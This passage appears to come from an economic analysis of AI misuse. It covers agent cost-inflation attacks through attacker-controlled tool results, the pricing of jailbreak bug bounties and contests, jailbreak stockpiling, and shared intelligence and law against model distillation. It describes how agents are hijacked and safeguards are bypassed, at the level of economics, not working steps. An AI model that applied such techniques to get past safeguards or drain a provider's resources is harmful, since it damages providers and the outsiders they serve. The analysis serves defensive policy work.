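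Continuous batching protects other customers from delays, but the provider still has to do the computation. If its processors would otherwise be idle, the extra work costs little more than electricity. If they are already fully used, the provider has to buy more or turn paying customers away.

### Agents that pay for the same text again

An attacker can also run up a bill without sending the model any queries. An agent works in steps and often uses outside tools, such as a document search. At each step, the program running the agent usually sends the model everything the tools have returned so far, and its operator pays for that text again. If the agent starts with *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, the total input over *N* steps is

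*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

With *P* and *T* both at 1,000 tokens, 10 steps use 55,000 input tokens and 50 steps use 1,275,000. At $8 per million tokens, they cost 44 cents and $10.20. OpenAI's lower price for cached input could cut the cost of 50 steps to about 89 cents.

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of sessions in which an attacker controls the results of a tool that the agent already uses. The 69 attack sessions with price data cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, and 51 passed a $0.10 cut-off. Nine ordinary sessions cost at most $0.025 each.

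Comparing those sessions exaggerates the effect because the ordinary ones had a different task. In another test, where every session ran for four steps, the basic version of the attack raised costs by only 25% to 31%. The largest losses came when the agent kept going, which is a good reason to limit the whole session as well as each answer.

### What a $20 subscriber can cost

Suppose computation costs a provider $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of its list price, and ignore the cost of input. A customer on a $20 plan who gets 100 answers a day of 500 tokens each uses 1.5 million tokens in 30 days. This costs the provider $15, leaving it $5 of the customer's $20.

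Another subscriber sends 100 prompts a day that each trigger 20,000 tokens. That comes to 60 million tokens a month, which cost the provider $600. The $20 monthly fee covers only the first day, so the provider loses $580. An attacker with 1,724 such accounts could make the provider lose about $1 million a month after collecting about $34,500 in fees.

If the plan limited each account to $60 worth of computation a month, the provider could lose at most $40 per account. Causing the same $1 million loss would then take 25,000 accounts and $500,000 in fees. A saboteur would need a very strong motive to spend that much, since they would earn nothing from the attack itself.

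The same damage costs an attacker much less on a free tier. tianpan.co suggests a daily cost ceiling for each account, but even with a ceiling of 5 cents, an account that lasts 30 days can cost the provider $1.50, almost six times the 26-cent price of a phone check.

### What the remedies cost

**Caps on output and reasoning** limit how much one answer can cost. At $40 per million tokens, an answer can cost up to $1.31 with a cap of 32,768 tokens, but only 16 cents with a cap of 4,096. Without a cap, models can produce extremely long answers. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) relaxed the limits and used altered images to make open models write up to 367 times as many tokens as usual.

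A low cap on output tokens also cuts off legitimate work. DeepSeek R1 used an average of 18,136 tokens on the competition problems in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a cap of 4,096 would cut off a typical solution. On Li and colleagues' small server, even a cap of 256 tokens didn't prevent a slowdown. A cap of 128 did, but it would be too low for most purposes.

Session budgets can cut off an agent just before it finishes. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 legitimate tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10 each, and it completed 13. Each of the nine tasks that the budget interrupted had passed nine of ten milestones. When the program could release up to $0.16 after checking that the agent had made progress, the agent completed 22. The test didn't separate the effect of the higher limit from that of the progress checks, so the higher limit alone may explain the improvement.

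Sessions averaged 10 or 11 cents under both rules, so the stricter budget saved very little. It also raised the cost of each finished task to about 20 cents, compared with about 12 cents under the flexible rule. The right budget also depends on the work, since $0.10 is generous for a document search but would stop a programming agent almost immediately.

Few developers seem to set a limit on cost. Zhang and colleagues examined the full code of 95 randomly chosen public projects that connect agents to tools. Only 17 had any of the safeguards they looked for, and only one limited cost. Some developers may set limits elsewhere, such as in their account settings.

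**Pricing by computation instead of by message** makes the sender pay for long answers. It removes most of the incentive to use a subscription to run up a provider's bill, but customers can no longer predict their own bills. Large companies already have this problem. Willison notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's subsidised individual plans are not available to companies such as Uber, which has set a spending cap for each employee. Metered pricing doesn't protect a business with a public chatbot unless it charges its visitors.

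Priority queues and fair scheduling share out computing time when demand is high. Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that paused each request after 1,024 tokens and moved it behind the others. This kept the service running under attack from a single user, but honest customers with long tasks had to wait repeatedly. Many hostile accounts could still congest the queue. Wang and colleagues recommend limiting each customer's total memory use across all their accounts, which works only if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same customer.

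A business can limit its chatbot bill with prepaid credit. According to a reply in the Google forum thread *How to figure out cost drivers?*, Gemini API requests stop when a prepaid balance reaches zero, as long as the customer caps any automatic top-ups. At 2.8 cents a query, $100 of credit pays for about 3,570 queries. Once the credit runs out, as with any hard limit, the chatbot stops working for real customers too.

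Doing nothing about occasional misuse may be cheaper than preventing it, as the column *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) argues. Twenty of the $1.20 programming tasks a month cost a shop $24. If shortening answers to prevent this drives away one customer worth $30, the shop loses more than it saves. It still needs a spending limit in case misuse becomes much more common.

### Real incidents

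Strangers have run up large bills for customers. In 2026 Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, woke up to a Google Cloud bill of A$25,673 (about US$18,400), although he had set a budget of A$10. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that someone had sent more than 60,000 requests overnight, which works out at about 31 US cents each. Davies first suspected a stolen API key. According to index.vn's *Setting a 200,000 VND spending alert*, he later concluded that the requests had gone through an app he had published months earlier.

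Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* explains that consumers on Google's flat plans can't overspend, while developers can set quotas and cloud customers can set budget alerts. The victim's budget only triggered an alert. Flat-plan consumers are therefore the best protected from a surprise bill, and Google pays for their excess use.

Other customers have reported similar bills on Google's developer forum, though nobody has established the causes publicly. *Urgent* describes a project that normally cost $3 a month and was charged $4,897 for 1.65 million requests in one day. *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike* reports a bill of $6,909 after more than a billion requests, 99% of which Google had rejected. Google's support team replied that it generally considers even unintended use "valid" unless a direct error by Google caused it.

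In the clearest cases, the attackers wanted the computation. Thieves used stolen keys to run up a $600,000 bill at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that METR didn't notice for weeks because its own experiments used so many tokens. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, from attackers looking for access to resell.

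None of these incidents shows an attacker deliberately wasting a model provider's money. The evidence for that kind of attack comes from laboratory tests. An attacker who gets free computation can usually gain more by using or selling it.

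## What should a provider pay for a reported jailbreak?

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can use it, sell it, publish it or keep quiet. Even keeping quiet is a problem for the provider, because the flaw stays open for the next person who finds it. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report the flaw to the provider instead. The provider gets the details early enough to act on them, and the finder usually promises to keep them secret.

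### Why the biggest rewards exclude jailbreaks

A programmer can usually fix an ordinary security flaw, such as one that lets one customer read another's conversations, by correcting the faulty code. Jailbreaks are harder to fix. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it left out model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

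OpenAI and Anthropic still treat jailbreaks differently from software vulnerabilities in their public bounty programs. The highest payouts reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) are for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, and the new rates do not extend those sums to jailbreaks. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty policy of May 2026 and asks people to report them by email.

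OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks from this programme too when it opened in March 2026. But it is the closest thing to a bounty on mass probing, because it accepts reports of model answers that reveal protected reasoning and of ways to get around OpenAI's controls on automation or evade a ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly handle jailbreaks through smaller programmes with their own rules. OpenAI pays for universal jailbreaks in biology through a private programme. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered rewards for universal jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a follow-on programme moved to a newer model. Mozilla's 0DIN, an independent buyer, pays for flaws in many companies' models at prices listed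 in its *Program Scope*. The security company Gray Swan also runs contests, and Kahn (2026) describes the latest in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, rates of November 2026 | Flaws in software | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses |
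| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, evaded bans | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2026, private | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 | $50,000 |
| Anthropic weapons bounty, May 2025, by invitation | A universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards | Up to $25,000 |
| Anthropic cyber programme, July 2026 | Cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None named in the announcement |
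| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | Hijacking agents through hidden instructions | $300,000 in total |
| 0DIN, 2026 | Getting past a model's safeguards | $500 to $1,000 |

The price of a jailbreak ranges from $500 to $50,000. Much of the difference comes from how broadly the jailbreak works, though even 0DIN now requires one to work across at least two of the boundaries it tests.

### Pay per hour

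A provider that offers a bounty pays only for successful jailbreaks, so it gets the failed attempts for free. Anthropic offered $15,000 in the 3,000-hour test of its prototype classifiers, and nobody won it. A single award, divided by the total hours that the 183 active participants worked, would have come to about $5 an hour.

A later public challenge had eight levels and paid better. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the bounty platform, reports more than 300,000 chats from 339 participants. Anthropic had advertised $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with one universal jailbreak. It paid $55,000 in total to four teams, only one of which had a fully universal jailbreak.

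The prize money came to $13,750 per winning team, $162 per participant and about 18 cents per chat. If each chat took a minute, the participants spent 5,000 hours and earned an average of $11 an hour, though most of them earned nothing.

The best figure for estimating a fair reward comes from Anthropic's later system with a probe and a classifier, whose one serious breach took 1,736 hours of testing, worth about $87,000 at $50 an hour. At the rewards in the table, the average pay would be much lower:

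| Reward for the one breach | Average per hour, all testers | Per hour for the winner, who took 30 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $14 | $833 |
| $50,000 | $29 | $1,667 |
| $87,000 | $50 | $2,900 |

There was only one breach, so the true number of hours per success could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, at either of the current rewards, a skilled tester who expects average luck would earn more in an ordinary job. The people who take part presumably expect to do better than average, enjoy the work or want the reputation.

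Gray Swan's $300,000 would buy 6,000 hours of work at $50 an hour, or 20 hours each from 300 people. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do the work because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's community grew to about 15,000 people, and Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged.

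A provider can also pay by the hour, which suits testers who can't afford to work for weeks and win nothing. The provider would then owe the full $87,000 even if nobody found a breach. A $50,000 prize costs the provider less whether or not anyone finds a breach, as long as enough good testers keep entering.

### What the finder could do instead

A finder who cares only about money will report a jailbreak if

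*g* × *R* > *V*

where *R* is the reward, *g* the chance that the provider actually pays it, and *V* the value of the finder's best alternative. *g* is below 1 because somebody else may report the same jailbreak first, or the provider may decide that it doesn't qualify.

For a criminal, *V* depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. Suppose it earns $1,000 a month while it works, and the chance that it still works halves every six months. Its expected lifetime is then 1.44 times that half-life, or 8.7 months, and its expected earnings are about $8,700. If *g* is 60%, the reward has to exceed $14,400. With a half-life of one month, expected earnings fall to $1,400 and the necessary reward to $2,400. A provider that finds and closes jailbreaks quickly can therefore pay less for the reports it still needs.

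A higher chance that others will soon find the same jailbreak shortens its useful life, which makes selling or using it less attractive, but it also lowers *g*. Someone whose jailbreak was easy to find should report it at once, before somebody else does.

Some buyers can outbid any ordinary bounty. Suppose a reseller replaces 10,000 closed accounts a week at $5 each. A method that halved the closures would save $25,000 a week, so OpenAI's maximum bounty of $7,500 for reporting it equals about two days' savings. A way to extract reasoning traces could be worth far more than that to a copier with a frontier training budget. A bounty can still attract a researcher who would never deal with either buyer, and it mostly has to compensate that researcher for their time.

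Instead of guessing the right price, a provider could start with a low reward and raise it until somebody reports a jailbreak. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed this method for software flaws in 2002. The reward at which a report arrives is a rough measure of how hard the system is to break. However, somebody who has already found a jailbreak may wait for a higher reward, and only the fear that someone else will report it first stops them.

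Finders can earn more by delaying a report if the reward later rises. OpenAI's biology bounty was $25,000 in April 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), and OpenAI later doubled it for the same model. A finder who had foreseen this would have gained by waiting unless the chance of losing the prize in the meantime was above 50%. OpenAI reduced the incentive to wait when it raised its rates for software flaws in November. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up bounties from the previous 30 days.

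Higher rewards can also keep people searching only up to a point. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied bounty platforms in 2017 and found that the chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls so quickly that larger payments can hardly make up for it. Researchers do better by moving to a newly opened programme, where the easy flaws remain. New models and features attract them for the same reason, and OpenAI plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing newly launched features.

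### What a report is worth to the provider

The most a provider should pay depends on what would have happened without the report. Suppose a jailbreak causes $20,000 of damage a month. If the report lets the provider fix it six months earlier than it would have alone, the report prevents $120,000 of damage. If somebody else would have reported it a week later, the first report prevents only about $4,600.

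The value of a report also depends on how many jailbreaks the fix blocks. If attackers can get around the fix by running another search, which costs $2,600 in the running example, the fix costs them $2,600 and delays them briefly. A provider that could run the same search itself shouldn't pay an outsider much more than that. Rewards of $50,000 make sense for jailbreaks that the provider's own searches miss and whose fix blocks a whole family of similar ones.

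Fixing a reported jailbreak can cost a provider more than the bounty for reporting it. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 stopped almost all uses of the technique that Amazon researchers had reported, so OpenAI's 2023 objection to treating jailbreaks as fixable bugs was too strong. But the extra false alarms cost money. If each blocked legitimate request costs 10 cents, a service with 100 million requests a day would lose $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, by blocking one more legitimate request in 10,000. That loss would exceed a $50,000 bounty after 50 days.

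Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. As Anthropic describes it, the scale adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

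The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other scores. For example, a jailbroken model that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but the same answer today would be level 0 because scanners already detect that flaw.

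This score would be a sensible basis for deciding what to fix, as Anthropic proposes, but a poor one for setting rewards. A jailbreak scores 0 on the last item if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential, and full marks if it is already public. A provider that tied rewards to the total would therefore pay less for difficult discoveries and discreet finders. A provider that wants to encourage both should leave the last item out of the reward calculation or reverse it.

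Some of the damage from a jailbreak has little to do with what attackers gain. Amazon's jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension, though it would have scored low for capability, since Anthropic found that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could produce the report's only exploit demonstration. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post on 0DIN's site, instead blames a viral jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic's account, which names Amazon's jailbreak as the cause, is more likely to be right because Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the evidence, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, gives the same cause.

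A larger bounty would probably not have prevented this, because Amazon's researchers were not working for prize money. An agreed severity scale might have helped more, by giving the government a reason to treat the report as minor.

### Are attackers saving their best jailbreaks?

A provider may see only the jailbreaks that people are willing to use or report now. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, argues that capable attackers may be holding back their strongest jailbreaks until models become more useful to them. They may prefer to wait because using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover.

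The essay supports this with a simple model. If *L* is the half-life of an unused jailbreak and *D* the time in which AI capabilities double, both in months, the expected value of waiting *t* months, relative to using the jailbreak today, is

2^(−*t*/*L*) × (1 + *t*/*D*)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is the growing value of what it unlocks, which the essay assumes rises by one unit with each doubling. The best time to wait is

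*t* = 1.44*L* − *D*

or zero if this is negative. For *D*, the essay uses 4.3 months, an estimate by METR of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling. Waiting then pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months:

| Half-life of the unused jailbreak | Best wait | Expected value compared with using it today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 times |
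| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 60 months | 82 months | 7.8 times |

The last row roughly matches software, where the essay cites an estimate that secret flaws survive a median of about five years. If jailbreaks lasted that long, a rational person with one worth $10,000 today would not hand it over for less than $78,000.

The best available evidence suggests that known jailbreaks don't last nearly that long. Hall reports that 130 jailbreaks from 0DIN's catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, three successive Anthropic models. The fall from 130 to 11 is about 3.6 halvings. Even if it had taken a full year, the half-life would be 3.4 months and the best wait about two and a half weeks.

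The comparison has problems. 0DIN sells a scanner based on its catalogue. The suspension also cut short its test of Fable 5, so the true count may be higher than 11. More importantly, people had already reported these jailbreaks, and a secret one should last longer. But a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's can stop a jailbreak the company has never seen, so the catalogue gives some idea of how much even a secret stock might lose when a provider changes its safeguards.

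Saving a jailbreak for later is also harder than saving a software flaw. The owner of a software exploit can test it on a private copy of the program, but checking whether a jailbreak still works on a closed model requires sending it to the provider, who may keep a record. Attackers can also use a jailbreak a few times a month and hope that nobody notices, whereas the essay's model allows only one big use or none.

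The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example. Its argument is a good reason not to treat a month with few reports as proof of strong safeguards, but it doesn't justify tripling the bounty, particularly since a state-funded group might not sell at any price.

A researcher who claims to be withholding a jailbreak may not have one. In July 2026 a researcher claimed to have a universal jailbreak and didn't release it. That is consistent with the stockpiling theory, but the researcher may instead have wanted a better offer, feared the damage, or been mistaken. A public claim takes little effort and can bring a lot of attention. Kovacs, of SecurityWeek, reported Anthropic's findings about examples that a researcher had shared in June. The company said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the others contained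 only general information from public sources.

A provider can't judge a jailbreak without seeing it, but after the provider sees it, the finder has nothing left to sell. A published reward with a fixed test helps, because the finder knows beforehand what counts as success. For example, OpenAI's 2026 biology test required one prompt to get answers to five set questions from a new chat. The finder still has to trust OpenAI to pay, but there is less room to dispute whether the prompt worked.

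### Duplicates, secrecy and machine-written reports

Anthropic's public bounty pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. These rules are reasonable for software, but for jailbreaks they would leave a lot to the provider's judgement, since two differently worded prompts may succeed for the same reason. A finder who expects the provider to call most reports duplicates will set *g* low and may look for another buyer. Under 0DIN's (2026) terms, the reward depends on when a report arrives as well as on its quality and impact.

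Secrecy lowers the value of a reward too. OpenAI's April biology programme put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. If publishing a jailbreak would bring its finder $10,000 worth of later work, a $50,000 reward that requires secrecy is worth only $40,000 to the finder. Secrecy can also leave outsiders unable to tell whether anyone has won, though it is easy to defend when the subject is biological weapons. In its public bounty, Anthropic asks researchers not to disclose a flaw until it agrees in writing. Anthropic also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies, so one discovery may earn several rewards.

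Bounties now also attract people who use language models to write plausible reports, which they submit in bulk. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 for this reason. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that less than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% before. If checking a report takes an hour and costs $60, that drop raises the cost of finding a valid one from $400 to $1,200.

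GitHub kept its bounty after a similar flood of reports but split it into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic's public bounty requires a working demonstration, and the company may close false or purely theoretical reports from scanners or AI.

Judging a jailbreak report costs far more than reproducing it. Running a claimed universal jailbreak ten times on each of ten questions takes 100 queries, which cost $2.80 at the sample price. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs three minutes to decide whether each answer is dangerous, judging them costs $500, the same as 0DIN's lowest reward for a jailbreak. A provider can save most of that $500 by using software to discard the refusals, so that the expert reads only the remaining answers.

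A provider could also ask for a small deposit with each report and refund it if the report is valid. With a $20 deposit and a $500 reward, someone whose reports are valid 1% of the time loses about $15 per report on average, while a researcher who is right half the time gains $240. But a deposit would put off some people in poorer countries, and a provider that rejected valid reports would be keeping the deposits of people it should have paid.

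Restricting entry is simpler. Anthropic said it made its 2025 programme invitation-only so that it could respond quickly. But an invitation list is most likely to leave out people with no record in the field, and the Melbourne lawyer was presumably once one of them.

Few of these programmes pay for flaws that let someone run up a bill. Anthropic's public bounty excludes denial-of-service attacks and problems with rate limits on endpoints that don't require a login. It also bans tools that generate a lot of traffic and requires researchers to label their requests with their HackerOne name, which helps to separate permitted testing from probing.

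### What a rising price would show

Rewards for universal jailbreaks have gone up. Anthropic's maximum rose from $15,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a prompt that got the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. By April 2026 OpenAI was offering the same sum for five answers, and it has since doubled the reward.

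Jailbreaks have probably become harder to find, but higher prices alone don't show this, because a price also rises when the thing is worth more to its buyers. Suppose a jailbreak yields 1,000 answers worth $5 each to a criminal. If the next model's answers are worth $10 each, the criminal will pay up to $10,000 instead of $5,000, even if the safeguards are just as easy to get past.

Rewards for ordinary software flaws rose over the same period. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws then more than quadrupled on average in November 2026. Stronger model safeguards can't explain these increases. AI companies have more money and more to lose, and they compete for a limited number of skilled testers. If providers hired most of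 those testers for private work, the price of a jailbreak could rise even if safeguards stayed the same.

A falling price would be just as ambiguous. It could mean that automated tools had made jailbreaks easy to find, or that providers were patching them so quickly that nobody wanted to buy one.

These rewards are also offers, not market prices, and nobody publishes reliable figures for what criminals pay each other for jailbreaks. An unclaimed reward is good evidence of security only if many capable people knew about it, could enter, and had no better use for a jailbreak. A private programme limited to vetted participants meets those conditions less well than a public one.

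The number of hours skilled people need to find a jailbreak is a more direct measure of difficulty. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, contestants often jailbroke open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but contestants usually jailbroke them within about a day. Anthropic's figure of 1,736 hours comes from a different test, so it isn't directly comparable. If providers ran the same test on each new model and published the hours, outsiders could tell a harder target from a more valuable one.

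## What can shared intelligence and law add?

Attackers who can't get past one provider's defences can try another provider, a cloud platform that hosts the same model, or a reseller. Much of the damage from misuse also falls on outsiders, such as fraud victims, rather than on providers. For both reasons, a provider that spends only what its own losses justify will spend too little on defence.

### Why each provider spends too little

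Economists call this problem interdependent security. In *Interdependent Security* (2003), Kunreuther and Heal gave the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a careless airline. If screening removes a 10% chance of a $10 million loss, it is worth $1 million. But screening is worth only $800,000 if there is also a 20% chance that a transferred bag destroys the plane. Airlines therefore have less reason to screen bags when other airlines are careless.

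Attackers of model endpoints deliberately choose the weak target. Suppose two providers of equal size face attackers who do $3 million of damage a year, $800,000 of it to the providers they use and $2.2 million to outsiders. A good defence costs each provider $500,000. If neither provider buys it, the attackers split evenly between them. If only one does, all the attackers move to the other. If both do, the attackers give up.

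| Who defends | Provider A pays or loses | Provider B pays or loses | Outsiders lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $400,000 | $400,000 | $2.2 million | $3 million |
| Only A | $500,000 | $800,000 | $2.2 million | $3.5 million |
| Both | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1 million |

While B is undefended, A would lose $100,000 by defending itself, and society would be $500,000 worse off because the attacks would happen anyway. Once B defends itself, A saves $300,000 by doing the same. A and B can therefore both stay undefended or both stay defended. Kunreuther and Heal showed that in such cases, persuading a few firms to invest in defense can lead the rest to follow.

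If the defence cost $900,000, neither provider would buy it even if the other already had, because its own loss is at most $800,000. Two defences would cost $1.8 million and prevent $3 million of damage, but the providers would save only $800,000 of that, so no agreement between them would make the purchase worthwhile. Somebody would have to make them pay for outsiders' losses or subsidise the defence.

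Investigations have a different problem, free riding. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) distinguishes systems whose security depends on everyone's combined effort, the weakest effort, or the best single effort. Tracing a reseller network is closest to the last, since one good investigation can help every provider. If an investigation costs $600,000 and saves each of the two providers $400,000, neither will pay for it alone. If they split the cost, each gains $100,000.

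Open-weight models limit how much providers can reduce misuse by cooperating. A November 2026 report by two committee chairs (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) warned that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model for a few thousand dollars in computing. An attacker who finds such a model good enough won't pay much more to get past a closed model's safeguards. But a copier who wants abilities that only closed models have can't switch to an open-weight model so easily.

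### What providers share

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. They also recommend that the companies share intelligence with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

The second recommendation looks the weakest. The same agencies report that copiers use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so altered answers will probably work best on the least capable copiers.

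Sharing is more promising because it gives a provider evidence it can't get alone. In the earlier example, where each suspicious request doubles the odds that an account belongs to a copier, four requests leave the probability at 0.16%. If four providers each saw four such requests and could tell that they came from the same customer, the probability would be 87%.

Sharing intelligence also makes accounts more expensive for attackers. Suppose an attacker uses a $20 payment card at four providers in turn, at a cost of $5 per provider. If the first provider to ban the card warns the other three, the attacker can use it at only one provider, and the cost per provider rises to $20.

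Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Such indicators can include network addresses and technical details of requests. The Frontier Model Forum is the main industry body for these exchanges, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. 新智元 reports that OpenAI plans to share its defensive methods with other companies and publish more details of the operations it disrupts.

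Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because companies don't publish how many warnings they exchange or how many bans result. Publishing monthly totals would reveal little to attackers, whereas publishing the indicators would show them what to change.

### What competition and privacy law allow

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Exchanging the network addresses of a fraud ring is unlikely to break that rule, and in 2014 the US antitrust agencies took this view of cyber threat data in general. Providers would take a much greater legal risk by agreeing on which customers to refuse or what to charge. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a proposed bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security. Even if most sharing is already legal, a warning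 that takes lawyers two weeks to approve will arrive too late to be of much use.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies firmer protection by shielding them from lawsuits over properly sharing threat data and exempting such sharing from federal antitrust law. But a stopgap measure keeps the act in force only until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The House's annual defence bill, which passed by 219 votes to 206 in July according to MeriTalk, would extend the act through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

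Business groups want the extension. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) argues that sharing makes attackers "work harder, spend more, and look elsewhere". Making attackers look elsewhere helps model providers only if the attackers don't move to another provider that has received no warning.

The act also may not cover all mass probing, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. The definition almost certainly covers an attacker who uses stolen keys, but it may not cover someone who copies a model through a paid consumer account and stays within the account's limits.

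Privacy law restricts what companies can put in a warning. Under the 2015 act, a company must first remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. In the European Union, network addresses and payment details can be personal data. EU law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process them, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Prompts are even more sensitive because they may contain medical records or a customer's business plans. A provider can reduce this risk by describing the pattern of a suspicious prompt instead of sharing its text.

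Shared mistakes can be costly too. In the earlier example, one provider's mistaken bans cost honest customers $10,000 in a week. If three other providers copy the bans without checking, the loss could reach $40,000, and those customers would have no other provider to use. Providers should therefore share evidence, but each should decide for itself what to do about the account.

### What a penalty adds to the attacker's bill

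The threat of legal action raises an attacker's expected cost by the chance of a penalty times its size. For the $2,600 attack in the running example, a 1% chance of a $100,000 penalty adds $1,000, while a 0.01% chance adds only $10.

Companies have more to lose. The low estimate of the query cost for 16 million exchanges with Claude was $528,000. If copying on that scale carried even a 5% chance of losing $100 million in business, the expected loss would be $5 million, more than nine times the query cost.

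The most obvious legal claim against a copier who breaks a provider's terms is breach of contract, but the provider has to find the person behind a false account, bring them to court and prove a loss. A copier who paid list price can argue that the provider lost nothing on the queries, and the cost of a shorter technical lead is hard to estimate.

The copier may also argue that copyright law overrides the contract. In 2024, a federal court in California dismissed X's claims against the data collector Bright Data, partly because copyright law overrode X's attempt to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. The same argument could apply to OpenAI, whose terms give customers whatever rights it has in the answers.

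Computer misuse law covers some attacks more clearly than others. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to obtain information don't break the act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Using a stolen API key clearly violates the act, and returning under a false name after a ban may well violate it, but opening an ordinary account and training a model on the answers probably doesn't.

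Trade secret law requires proof that is hard to get from outside the competitor's company. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), a Chinese article on the American debate, notes that it is difficult to link a provider's outputs to a competitor's abilities. A provider would probably have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces than over answers it sells to anyone with an account.

### What the US government has done

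The most direct proposal is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced in the U.S. House in April. It would give the government 180 days to identify both foreign companies that extract the abilities of closed American models and foreign sellers of fraudulent accounts. The State Department would publish a list of the extractors. Officials would also vote on adding future offenders to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to a company. The president could also block offenders' property and transactions.

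The bill would let the president impose sanctions for past extraction campaigns, but the Entity List vote would cover only extraction that occurs after the government finishes its first assessment. The campaigns alleged so far would therefore not trigger a vote.

Model owners could also report attacks to the Commerce Department voluntarily and in confidence. Other providers would benefit only if the department passed those reports on quickly. Since MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day, a month's delay would make a warning much less useful.

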